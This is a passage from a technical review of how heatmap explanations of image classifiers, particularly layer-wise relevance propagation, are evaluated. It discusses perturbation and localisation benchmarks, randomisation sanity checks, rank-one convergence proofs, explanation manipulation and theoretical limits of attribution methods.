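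Samek and colleagues used only one block size, so it is unclear how much their ranking depends on it. The same is true of the BagNet masking test, which used 8-pixel blocks. Repeating either test with several block sizes would show at what scale one map is better than another.

### Altered pictures and the training data

Replacing 100 squares of a photograph with coloured noise may lower a classifier's score because the picture no longer resembles the ordinary photographs in its training data, even if the squares covered nothing important. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) raise this objection in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, although Samek had helped to develop region perturbation. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) note in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* that the shape and position of a blanked patch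 may also influence the classifier.

Comparing each map with a random order of blocks removes part of the problem, since both versions of the picture contain the same amount of noise. But the noise may not do the same damage, because a map that highlights an object tends to select adjacent blocks, which merge into one large patch, while a random order scatters them.

Another way to avoid testing a classifier on unfamiliar pictures is to retrain it on the altered ones. In the "remove and retrain" test, researchers replace the pixels that the heatmaps mark as most relevant with the average colour and train a new network on the resulting pictures. They then compare its accuracy with that of a network trained on pictures in which randomly chosen pixels were replaced. Arras and colleagues object that this test measures a different network from the one the maps explain. For example, a classifier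 might recognise horses by a copyright tag, and its maps might correctly highlight the tag. A new network trained without the tag could learn to recognise the horses themselves and be just as accurate, so the test would count the correct maps as poor.

Researchers can also fill the gap with plausible content, such as more grass where a sheep stood. The result then depends on the filling program. If a bicycle's wheel is removed, a good program might paint it back in, and the score would hardly change even though the wheel was important. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) suggests that tests of weather models should alter physically linked quantities together to keep the altered state realistic. The equivalent for photographs would be to remove whole objects, but this cannot test a heatmap's finer detail.

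None of these replies fully answers the objection. A ranking of heatmaps would be much harder to dismiss if it stayed the same whether pixels were replaced with random colours, blurred or filled with plausible content than if it were based on only one of these methods. Alternatively, a test can leave the image unaltered and use a task in which the location of the evidence is known.

### Questions about geometric objects

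CLEVR-XAI, the test that Arras and colleagues built, uses computer-generated scenes of 3 to 10 geometric objects on a grey surface. A network receives a scene and a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" For 39,761 simple questions, the answer depends on one object, and the software that draws the scene records which pixels belong to that object. The network answered 98.2% of these questions correctly.

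Arras and colleagues measure localisation in two ways. Mass accuracy is the share of all relevance that lies on the target object. Rank accuracy is the share of the $K$ most relevant pixels that lie on the object, where $K$ is the number of pixels in the object. The object covers 2.6% of the image on average, so a random map would score about 0.03 on either measure.

| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
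|---|---|---|
| LRP, $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$, with first-layer rule at the pixels | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| LRP, $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Gradient map | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 |

(Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a reference image to the picture and multiplies it by the difference between the two. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back.)

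The choice of rule made a large difference. Using the epsilon rule only in the last three layers worked as well as the best LRP setting or slightly worse. Using it in all fully connected layers was consistently worse, and Arras and colleagues report that it performed "very poorly" when they used it throughout the network.

These figures are best cases, because Arras and colleagues tried several variants of each method and ten ways of combining the three colour channels, then reported the best combination on the same questions. For mass accuracy, the best combinations square the relevance values, which removes their signs and favours maps with a few very bright pixels. If one pixel on the object has a relevance of 3 and one outside has 1, the object's share is 75% before squaring and 90% afterwards.

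Grad-CAM's poor result is partly due to its coarse heatmap. The network's four convolutions have 3×3 kernels and a stride of 2, so by the recurrence from the first section its final units have receptive fields 31 pixels wide and lie 16 pixels apart. The smaller target objects cover 189 pixels on average, less than one 16×16 square of the Grad-CAM grid. For targets of more than 1,000 pixels, Grad-CAM's rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55 while LRP's barely changed (0.72 to 0.73), which closed most of the gap between them.

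Bach and colleagues' objection to object outlines applies here too, because the network could recognise a shape partly from the empty space or shadow around it. Arras and colleagues therefore repeated the test with questions about colour, which the network can answer only from the object itself. LRP scored almost the same, with a mass accuracy of 0.87 and a rank accuracy of 0.73.

They counted only correct answers because a map can score badly on a wrong answer even when it shows what led to the mistake. In one example, the network was asked for the colour of a yellow ball and answered "brown", and the LRP map highlighted a brown cylinder. The map had a mass accuracy of 0, but it probably showed the source of the mistake correctly.

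### Grids of photographs

Another test, the grid pointing game, joins four photographs of different classes into a 2×2 grid, so that it is known where the evidence for each class should be. The score of a map for one class is the share of its positive relevance that falls on the photograph of that class. A uniform map scores 0.25 and a perfect one scores 1. Rao and colleagues used only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence.

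The network still sees all four photographs at once. If two of them show different breeds of dog, features of one may raise the score for the other breed, and a map that correctly shows this loses points. Rao and colleagues proposed two stricter versions in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) and added LRP in the extended study of 2023. In DiFull, each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own final classifier. The other photographs cannot affect its score, so any relevance on them is an error. DiPart separates only the final classifiers, so a unit near a border can still respond to the neighbouring photograph if its receptive field reaches that far. With small receptive fields, the two versions give nearly the same results.

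DiFull exposed a fault in Grad-CAM. Two of the four photographs showed the same class, and Grad-CAM highlighted both, although only one could influence the class score, because it averages the gradient over all positions. LRP and the gradient methods had almost perfect results, since no gradient reaches a disconnected photograph. But Rao and colleagues also show that a network can be rewritten, without changing its output, so that LRP gives high relevance to pixels with no influence.

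In the ordinary grid test, LRP was the best method overall on VGG-19 and ResNet-152, but only with suitable rules. Rao and colleagues varied $\gamma$ in the convolutional layers and plotted the scores:

| Setting in the convolutional layers | Localisation in the grid test |
|---|---|
| $\gamma=0$ (epsilon rule), 0.001 or 0.01 | Poor, especially at the pixels |
| Larger $\gamma$, including the usual 0.25 | High at all depths |
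| No limit on $\gamma$ (same as $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$) | High at all depths |

Their explanation weakens the result as evidence for LRP. With $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$, relevance keeps its sign from the last convolutional layer down to the pixels. LRP, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients all localise well at that layer, so the rule starts with a good coarse map and carries it down. It does this by omitting negative contributions in the layers between, which are part of what the network computed. The score counts only positive relevance, so it does not reflect this omission.

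The grid test also cannot detect most blur, because each photograph is 224 pixels wide. Blurring can even raise the score. When Rao and colleagues smoothed Integrated Gradients maps for VGG-19 with a Gaussian whose standard deviation was about 64 pixels, the smoothed maps scored higher than Grad-CAM at the last layer. A high score shows that the relevance is on the right photograph, but not whether the fine detail is correct.

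### A forecast with known equations

Higgs and colleagues tested LRP on a problem without images, the Lorenz-63 system, where they could calculate a reference value for the relevance of each input. The system has three equations for three quantities and is a standard example of chaos in weather research. A small ReLU network learned to predict the three quantities a short time ahead with an error of 0.67%.

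Because the equations are known, the derivative of the true forecast $F_j$ with respect to each input $x_i$ is also known. The reference for LRP is $x_i\,\partial F_j/\partial x_i$, the physical equivalent of gradient times input. The researchers first used the epsilon rule ($\varepsilon=0.1$) throughout the network. In two other versions, they replaced it in one layer, with the gamma rule in one version and with $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ in the other.

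The maps from the epsilon and gamma rules had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient times input. When a single layer used $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$, the correlation fell to 0.68. Gradient times input and the other two LRP versions also had correlations of at least 0.86 with the size of the physical reference values, while the version with $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ was below 0.86.

The rule that did best in CLEVR-XAI did worst in the Lorenz test. A forecast often depends on opposing influences that nearly balance, and this rule discards one side. The scores in the tests with objects and photographs could not penalise this omission, because they either counted only positive relevance or removed the signs. The Lorenz result doesn't show that the epsilon rule is better for photographs, since a network with three inputs has none of the noise that accumulates in a deep image classifier.

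The reference describes the physics, not the network, so a mismatch may mean that either the map or the network is wrong. Agreement was worst in the calm parts of the system, where the forecasts were most accurate. Errors grow slowly there, so a network can forecast well without learning the correct dependence on each input.

### Larger networks and localisation

All these tests compare maps of the same network. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, compared networks of different sizes. They used 11 models from three families (ResNet, DenseNet and vision transformer) and three image datasets with hand-marked outlines: chest X-rays of COVID-19, chest X-rays of collapsed lungs, and pets. They did not include LRP among their five explanation methods, which were gradient maps, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP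 (a related method with random reference images), Grad-CAM and a test that shuffles patches between images.

They measured rank accuracy, as in CLEVR-XAI, and a second score that also depends on whether negative values lie outside the outline. The largest model of a family scored significantly higher than the smaller ones in only 11 of 90 comparisons. A smaller model matched or beat it in 31, and the other 48 showed no significant difference. Even the significant differences were mostly very small.

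The maps showed little localisation to begin with. The outlines cover 29.7% of the average pet picture, so a random ranking of pixels would have a rank accuracy of about 0.30. Gradient maps reached 0.337 for ResNet-18 and 0.345 for ResNet-101. For collapsed lungs, where the marked area is 1.4% of the picture, all rank accuracies were between 0.009 and 0.033, although most of the networks classified the X-rays fairly well. The networks may have used evidence outside the outlines, or the maps may have been too noisy to show the evidence inside them. Covering the marked areas and recording the change in score would help distinguish these explanations.

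The study provides only indirect evidence about receptive fields. ResNet-101 has a much larger receptive field than ResNet-50, but it also has more layers and weights, and all of these could affect the maps. The result gives no reason to expect a larger network to produce sharper or better-placed maps. No one has yet made this comparison for LRP, and the grid tests suggest that the outcome would depend heavily on the propagation rule.

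## Proofs and randomisation tests that limit what a map can claim

Conservation fixes the total of a heatmap but little else. When a unit passes relevance to $n$ inputs, conservation supplies one equation for $n$ messages, so $n-1$ remain free. For a score of 2 with terms 3 and −1, the relevances (3, −1), (1.5, 0.5) and (−1, 3) all sum to 2. The pair (1.5, 0.5) is the counterexample of Bach and colleagues, in which every input's relevance has the same sign as the score.

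### Relevance as optimal transport

Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, treat the choice of a rule as a problem in optimal transport, the study of how to move a quantity from one place to another at the lowest cost. Here the quantity is relevance, which flows along the network's connections from the score to the pixels, and the cost measures how far the flow departs from a reference pattern.

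The reference assigns a number $\rho_{ij}$ to the connection between input $i$ and unit $j$, based on the activations. Dividing by the unit's total gives the proportions $K_{ij} = \rho_{ij}/\sum_k \rho_{kj}$. Let $p_{ij} = R_{i\leftarrow j}/R_j$ be the share of unit $j$'s relevance that actually goes to input $i$. If relevance and reference are both non-negative, the cost of a flow is

$$\sum_j R_j \sum_i p_{ij}\,\log\frac{p_{ij}}{K_{ij}}$$

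The inner sum is the relative entropy, which is zero when the shares equal the reference proportions and positive otherwise. Only one flow that conserves relevance has zero cost, namely $R_{i\leftarrow j} = K_{ij}R_j$. When the positive contributions are the reference, this flow is the rule with $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$. An extended cost that also compares signs gives the basic rule and the other alpha-beta rules.

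The theorem gives the optimal relevances for a chosen reference, but Gibaru and Nyiri state that it neither selects a reference nor guarantees a faithful map. The optimal flow always copies the reference proportions exactly, so the minimisation involves no trade-off between the reference and conservation. Even Bach and colleagues' useless example is optimal if the reference is the absolute size of the terms, (3, 1), which gives relevances of 1.5 and 0.5.

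Gibaru and Nyiri also tried a cost function that compares the amounts flowing along each connection instead of the shares, and called the result Sinkhorn relevance propagation. Suppose an input feeds two hidden units through connections that both have a reference of 1, and the hidden units feed a score of 5 through connections with references of 4 and 1. LRP sends 4 through the first hidden unit because only the upper layer affects the split. The Sinkhorn version balances both layers and sends about 3.33.

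Multiplying the first hidden unit's activation by 9 and dividing its outgoing weight by 9 leaves the network's score unchanged. LRP still sends a relevance of 4 through the unit, but the Sinkhorn version now sends about 4.29. The Sinkhorn version was also less useful on VGG-16. It took 22 seconds per picture instead of 0.16, and in photographs of pets it placed 64% of the absolute relevance on the animal, compared with 82% for the rule with $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ and 58% for a random map.

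### Why positive-only rules lose the upper layers

Some references have a more serious defect that appears only when many layers are stacked. Passing relevance through a layer multiplies the relevance vector by a matrix. Column $j$ holds the shares that unit $j$ gives to its inputs, so each column sums to 1. With $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$, no share is negative.

A network with two units per layer is enough to show the problem. Let every layer divide relevance according to

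$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4\\ 0.3 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose one version of the upper layers puts all the relevance on the first unit, and another puts it all on the second. The table gives the share of relevance that reaches the first unit lower in the network.

| Layers passed | All relevance starts on unit 1 | All relevance starts on unit 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
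| 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.583 | 0.556 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 0.5725 | 0.5700 | 0.0024 |

Each layer multiplies the difference between two starting points by $0.7-0.4=0.3$. After five layers, even opposite starting points produce almost the same map, so the map no longer shows what the upper layers did.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved this for much more general products of non-negative matrices. As the number of layers grows, the product approaches a matrix of rank one. The columns of a non-negative matrix span a cone, and mixing them in non-negative amounts gives vectors inside that cone, so the cone narrows with each layer. Multiplying a rank-one matrix $c\gamma^\top$ by any vector $v$ gives $c(\gamma^\top v)$, a multiple of the same vector $c$. The upper layers can then change only the brightness or the overall sign of the map,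 and scaling the colours removes the brightness. The proof requires the sequence of matrices to converge to a matrix with no zero column and no two orthogonal columns.

Real networks have a finite number of layers, so the theorem alone doesn't show how much information a given map has lost. Sixt and colleagues measured this by replacing the relevance of the final layer with two random vectors, passing both back through the network by the same rule, and computing the cosine of the angle between the results. A cosine of 1 means the two maps differ only in scale. They used 200 pictures, with five random vectors for each.

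With $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$, the median cosine exceeded 0.999999 even in a six-layer network. With $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$, shares can be negative, so the theorem no longer applies, but the cosine still reached at least 0.99 on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. With $\alpha=5$, $\beta=4$, convergence was weaker on VGG-16 but still considerable on ResNet-50, and the maps were noisier.

The basic rule avoids this convergence because it allows negative shares and does not favour positive contributions. A unit with contributions of 3 and −1 passes on shares of 1.5 and −0.5. If a neighbouring unit has the contributions reversed, the layer doubles the difference between two starting points instead of shrinking it. More generally, the basic rule equals gradient times input, and Sixt and colleagues found no convergence for gradients. These large shares of opposite sign also make the rule's maps noisy.

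Region size affects how far the convergence reaches. Units in a layer with 1×1 kernels share no inputs with units at other positions, so their relevances converge only within each position. Larger kernels overlap and mix relevance across positions. In ResNet-50, the last convolutions work on a 7 by 7 grid, where a few 3×3 kernels cover most of the picture, so the maps converge as a whole.

### Replacing learned weights with random ones

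The weight-randomisation test checks for the same fault without analysing the rule. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of a trained network with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and compared each new map with the original. A map that hardly changes cannot depend much on what the network has learned.

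When the weights of Inception v3, a deep classifier, were randomised in 17 steps, gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, while Guided Backpropagation maps barely changed. Sixt and colleagues later found a bug that had made the Guided Backpropagation maps look more constant than they were, but the method still failed when they repeated the test. With gradient times input, the bird in one picture remained recognisable after several steps, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar to the original. The ranking by signed value, however, lost its correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were random.

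Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training examples. For handwritten digits, gradient times input still showed the shape of the digit. This method multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, so the digit appears in the map whatever the gradient is, and the blank background stays blank. Someone judging the maps by eye could easily have mistaken them for explanations of a properly trained network.

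They did not test LRP itself. Sixt and colleagues tested it on VGG-16, comparing the maps from before and after randomisation. They used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and is 1 when they are identical. For the converging rules, SSIM stayed close to 1 even after randomisation reached the convolutional layers. With $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$, randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole map, so they counted a reversed map as similar. The basic rule was among the methods whose maps clearly changed.

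### The case against the test

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues, most of whom had helped to develop LRP, objected to using the randomisation test to rank methods. They had noticed that its results disagreed with those of tests that alter pixels. When they replaced the 30 highest-ranked regions of a picture with blurred copies, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP were much better at finding influential regions than gradient maps, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients.

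One of their objections concerns SSIM, which is the product of two factors. One factor compares the average values of two patches $A$ and $B$, and the other compares their patterns. Leaving out a small constant that keeps the denominator above zero, the pattern factor is

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)}$$

If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the SSIM. A generator of random maps would therefore get an excellent score without explaining anything. Gradient maps of deep networks resemble noise, so they score better in the test for a reason unrelated to the weights.

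Another objection is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network unchanged. If the untouched lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no random layer above them can make the score depend on it. Units with large activations are also likely to remain influential. Suppose two groups have the same number of units, one group's activations are at least five times as large as the other's, and random weights give the stronger group a positive total contribution. By Binder and colleagues' formula, the probability that the weaker group contributes more is only about 6%. It rises to 25% if the weaker group has 25 times as many units.

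Skip connections preserve even more when a layer is randomised. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolution near the top of ResNet-34, the scores of the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores. The LRP map barely changed, because most of the relevance passed through the skip connection. A completely different map would have been misleading, since the network had changed only a little.

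Other researchers found that the result depends on the experiment. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used tasks in which pictures contained more than one object. Both gradient maps and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps clearly differed from those of a random network. The paper therefore concludes that the test itself gives no reason to prefer one method to the other. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that methods which leave the gradient unmodified do respond to random weights, but that the outcome depends on the randomisation method.

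Binder and colleagues make a good case against ranking methods by SSIM, but they still accept the randomisation test as a way to check whether the weights affect the map at all. Their objections don't remove the convergence problem, because Sixt and colleagues' cosine measurement uses neither SSIM nor random weights. Persistent activations would explain why maps stay partly similar after randomisation, but an SSIM close to 1 is much more than partial similarity.

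The pixel tests don't validate the converging rules either, because most ImageNet pictures show one prominent object. A map that highlights this object for every class will include pixels that influence the result for the correct class. It can therefore do well when the test blurs those pixels, without showing why the network chose that class over another.

### Bounds on the relevance values

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, offer a mathematical reason for LRP's weak response to random weights. The alpha-beta rule divides each contribution by a sum of contributions, so multiplying all of a unit's weights by 10 leaves the shares unchanged. A gradient would become ten times as large. For a network of $n$ layers that starts with a total relevance of 1, they prove that the values of an LRP map lie within a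 range of width

$$2^{n-1}(1+2\beta)(1+\beta)^{n-1}\quad\text{for }\beta>0$$

and within a range of width 1 for $\beta=0$. Neither bound contains the size of the weights, whereas the corresponding bound for gradients multiplies the sizes of all layers' weights together.

This explains why LRP values don't explode or vanish when random weights are larger or smaller than the learned ones. It explains much less about why the pattern of the map stays the same, which rank-one convergence explains better. With $\beta=1$ and 16 layers, the range is about 3 billion wide, so almost any two maps fit within it. The basic rule's shares don't depend on the scale of the weights either, yet that rule responds strongly to randomisation.

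The 2025 experiments by Binder and colleagues are consistent with this. They averaged maps over 25 noisy copies of a picture, repeated this with 25 other copies and measured the distance between the two averages. On ResNet-50, the distance was 447 times as large for gradients as for LRP with $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$. After they scaled the averages to equal length, the ratio fell to 2.2, and LRP with $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ had no advantage over gradients. Heatmaps and randomisation tests normally use scaled maps, which the theory does not cover.

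### Nearly the same map for cat and dog

The class enters at the top of the network, so if the upper layers have little influence on the map, the class also has little influence. Sixt and colleagues computed maps with $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ for a picture containing a cat and a dog. The maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" looked the same, and after scaling, the absolute differences over all pixels added up to 0.000371. More generally, SSIM between the map for the correct class and one for a random class was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. This test changes no weights, so the objections to randomisation don't apply.

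Gibaru and Nyiri found the same in 2026 when they compared the absolute maps of the two highest-scoring classes. A rank correlation of 1 means that the pixels have the same order in both maps. Gibaru and Nyiri measured faithfulness by blurring blocks of 16 by 16 pixels in the two-curve removal test, where a larger area means a more faithful map.

| Rule in every layer of VGG-16 | Rank correlation between the two classes | Faithfulness |
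|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.76 | 0.053 |
| $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ | 1.00 | 0.431 |
| $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$, corrected to conserve relevance | 1.00 | 0.431 |
| Sinkhorn | 1.00 | 0.329 |
| Random map | – | −0.001 |

The two highest-scoring classes often look alike, so some agreement between their heatmaps is reasonable, and noise may explain part of the basic rule's lower correlation. Even so, the rules that did best when the picture was blurred ranked the pixels identically for two different classes, which the faithfulness test cannot detect.

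The composite rules that practitioners use partly solve this problem. Sixt and colleagues tested the combination that Kohlbrenner and colleagues recommend, which applies the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutions. On VGG-16, the upper layers regained some influence over the heatmap, but they changed only the brightness of whole areas and not the fine structure within them. Such a map can show, for example, that the network located a dog on the left of an image, but it is much weaker evidence that the dog's ear mattered more than its nose. On ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the combination did not solve the problem.

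Contrastive LRP, which Gu, Yang and Tresp proposed in 2018, subtracts one map from another. It computes a map $R^{k}$ from the score of class $k$ alone and a map $R^{\neg k}$ from all the other scores, divides each by its sum and keeps the positive differences:

$$R = \max\Big(0,\ \frac{R^{k}}{\sum_p R_p^{k}} - \frac{R^{\neg k}}{\sum_p R_p^{\neg k}}\Big)$$

The contrastive map does depend on the class, but scaling its colours can exaggerate a small difference. In the two-unit network, the maps after five layers are (0.5725, 0.4275) and (0.5700, 0.4300), and their positive difference is about (0.0024, 0). After scaling, the first unit appears to hold all the relevance, although its share is only 0.24 percentage points larger in one map than in the other. Sixt and colleagues conclude that the subtraction makes the remaining difference visible but does not restore what the convergence removed.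 A contrastive map is still the better choice for explaining why the network favours one class over another, provided that its user also checks the size of the difference before scaling.

### Changing the map without changing the prediction

Someone can also deliberately alter a map to mislead viewers. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made barely visible changes to pictures that kept the network's output roughly the same but turned the explanation into almost anything they chose. In one case, the new map was a line of text stating that the explanation had been manipulated.

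With LRP's basic rule, a single ReLU can produce such a jump. Suppose a unit receives contributions of 5 and −5.001, and its output adds directly to the score. The unit is inactive and passes on no relevance. If a tiny change to the picture turns −5.001 into −4.999, the unit switches on with an activation of 0.001. The score rises by only 0.001, but the unit now sends relevances of 5 and −4.999 to its inputs. With $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$, it would send 0.001 and 0.

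Gibaru and Nyiri observed the effect on VGG-16 using random noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001, which switched 176 of the network's 13.6 million ReLUs and changed the winner in 2,785 max-pooling blocks. The basic rule's map changed by 1.5%, and the maps of three alpha-beta rules by 0.06% to 0.11%. Random noise is a mild test, because an attacker can search for the most damaging change. The comparison also shows that ignoring negative contributions makes a map more stable but less dependent on the upper layers.

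Dombrowski and colleagues trace the vulnerability to the geometry of the network's output. They derive an upper limit on how much an attack can change an explanation, and use it to design methods that make explanations more robust. These methods help against altered images but not against altered networks.

Realistic photographs occupy a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel combinations. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that someone can freely choose a network's slopes in the directions that lead away from this surface without changing the network's outputs on it. For example, if two neighbouring pixels always have equal values in real pictures, the scores $x_1+x_2$ and $11x_1-9x_2$ agree on every real picture. But when both pixels equal 1, the basic rule gives relevances of (1, 1) for the first formula and (11, −9) for the second.

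Both maps correctly describe the formula behind them, so a better propagation rule would not remove the difference. One could instead discard the part of the gradient that points away from realistic images, since only the rest affects how the network treats such images. This requires a good model of realistic images, which is hard to obtain for photographs.

### What remains of deep Taylor decomposition

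Deep Taylor decomposition was meant to derive the propagation rules from an expansion around a root point, and people have cited it as a reason to trust the maps. *A Rigorous Study of the Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) showed that the theory yields only gradient times input if the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, and that it can justify any explanation if the root points move with the input.

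The relevances further down a network depend on how the chosen root changes with the inputs, as well as on the root itself. For example, a unit that computes $\max(0, a_1 - a_2)$ has an activation of 2 at inputs $(3, 1)$ and reaches zero wherever both inputs have the same value $s$. Choosing the root $(1, 1)$ gives the inputs relevances of $a_1 - s = 2$ and $-(a_2 - s) = 0$. The next step down the network uses the slope of the first relevance, $a_1 - s$. If $s$ stays at 1, the slope with respect to $a_1$ is 1. If $s = 1 + 2(a_1 - 3)$, the root and relevances at this input are the same, but the slope is −1, so the next layer's relevances would have the opposite sign.

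Sixt and Landgraf also found in experiments that the usual root points lie outside the region around the picture where the network is linear, so the Taylor expansion is not valid at those points. The best reply is that the rules don't need the derivation. Each rule can still serve as a comparison with a stated reference input, and the evidence from altered pictures and known objects is independent of the theory. But the theory can't be cited as proof that a map is correct.

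### An impossibility theorem and whether it covers LRP

Sarpong and Commey argue that every method of this kind makes assumptions, and they point to a study in which six methods' explanations of the same predictions had a median rank correlation below 0.5. They conclude from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) that such disagreement is mathematically unavoidable.

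The theorem covers only methods that are both complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its relevances add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, and linear if its map of a sum of two models is the sum of their maps. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently flexible models, a method with both properties can do no better than guessing at questions like whether increasing a feature would raise the score.

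The intuition needs only one pixel. Compare the scores

$$f(x) = \max(0, x),\qquad g(x) = 3\max(0, x) - 4\max(0, x-0.5)$$

$f$ and $g$ are both 0 at $x=0$ and 1 at $x=1$, so a complete method must give the pixel a relevance of 1 in both cases. But at $x=1$, making the pixel slightly brighter raises $f$ and lowers $g$.

LRP only partly meets the conditions. The basic rule gives the pixel a relevance of 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$, and leaves the remaining 2 with the bias of $-0.5$. This rule avoids the problem here because the pixel relevances don't add up to the score. With $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$, the pixel gets a relevance of 1 in both cases, which is the failure in question. But that rule isn't linear, since it ignores a model with a negative score when explaining the sum of two models. Two networks that compute the same function can also get different LRP maps, whereas the theorem assumes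 that a map depends only on the function.

The theorem therefore does not cover LRP as a whole, although the example shows that LRP can fail in the same way. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a concrete question and answering it by evaluating the model repeatedly, and this advice applies whether or not the theorem does. For example, to find out whether a brighter pixel raises the score, one can brighten the pixel and run the model again.

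### Pixels that count only together

Even a perfect rule could give only one number per pixel. The following three classifiers each take two pixels as input, both with the value 1, and output a score of 1.

| What the classifier needs | Score | Map with $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ | Score after setting one pixel to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pixels | $\max(0, x_1+x_2-1)$ | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| Either, with both counting separately | $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
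| At least one pixel | $\max(0, x_1+x_2)-\max(0, x_1+x_2-1)$ | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |

The maps are identical, although removing one pixel reduces the first classifier's score to 0, halves the second's and leaves the third's unchanged. The basic rule gives different maps, (1, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0), because it assigns different amounts of relevance to the biases. But the blank map for the third classifier doesn't show that removing both pixels would reduce its score to 0.

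A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels and about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, so a heatmap with one value per pixel cannot show the effect of each pair, let alone of larger groups. This limit matters most for classifiers with large receptive fields, which can learn how distant parts of an object fit together.

A heatmap also doesn't show which units connect a region with the score. To find them, Gibaru and Nyiri trace relevance through the hidden layers separately for each region. They applied the rule with $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ to VGG-16 on 200 photographs of cats and dogs. The head typically covered 21% of the picture and received 51% of the pixel relevance. Half of the head's relevance passed through only 24 of the 512 feature maps in the last convolutional layer, and only three feature maps were among the ten most important for both the head and the body.

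This suggests that the network largely recognises heads and bodies separately, but it shows only how one rule distributes relevance, not what would happen without those units. Testing whether the network needs head and body together requires covering each separately and then both at once, as Brendel and Bethge did with parts of photographs, and comparing the changes in the score.
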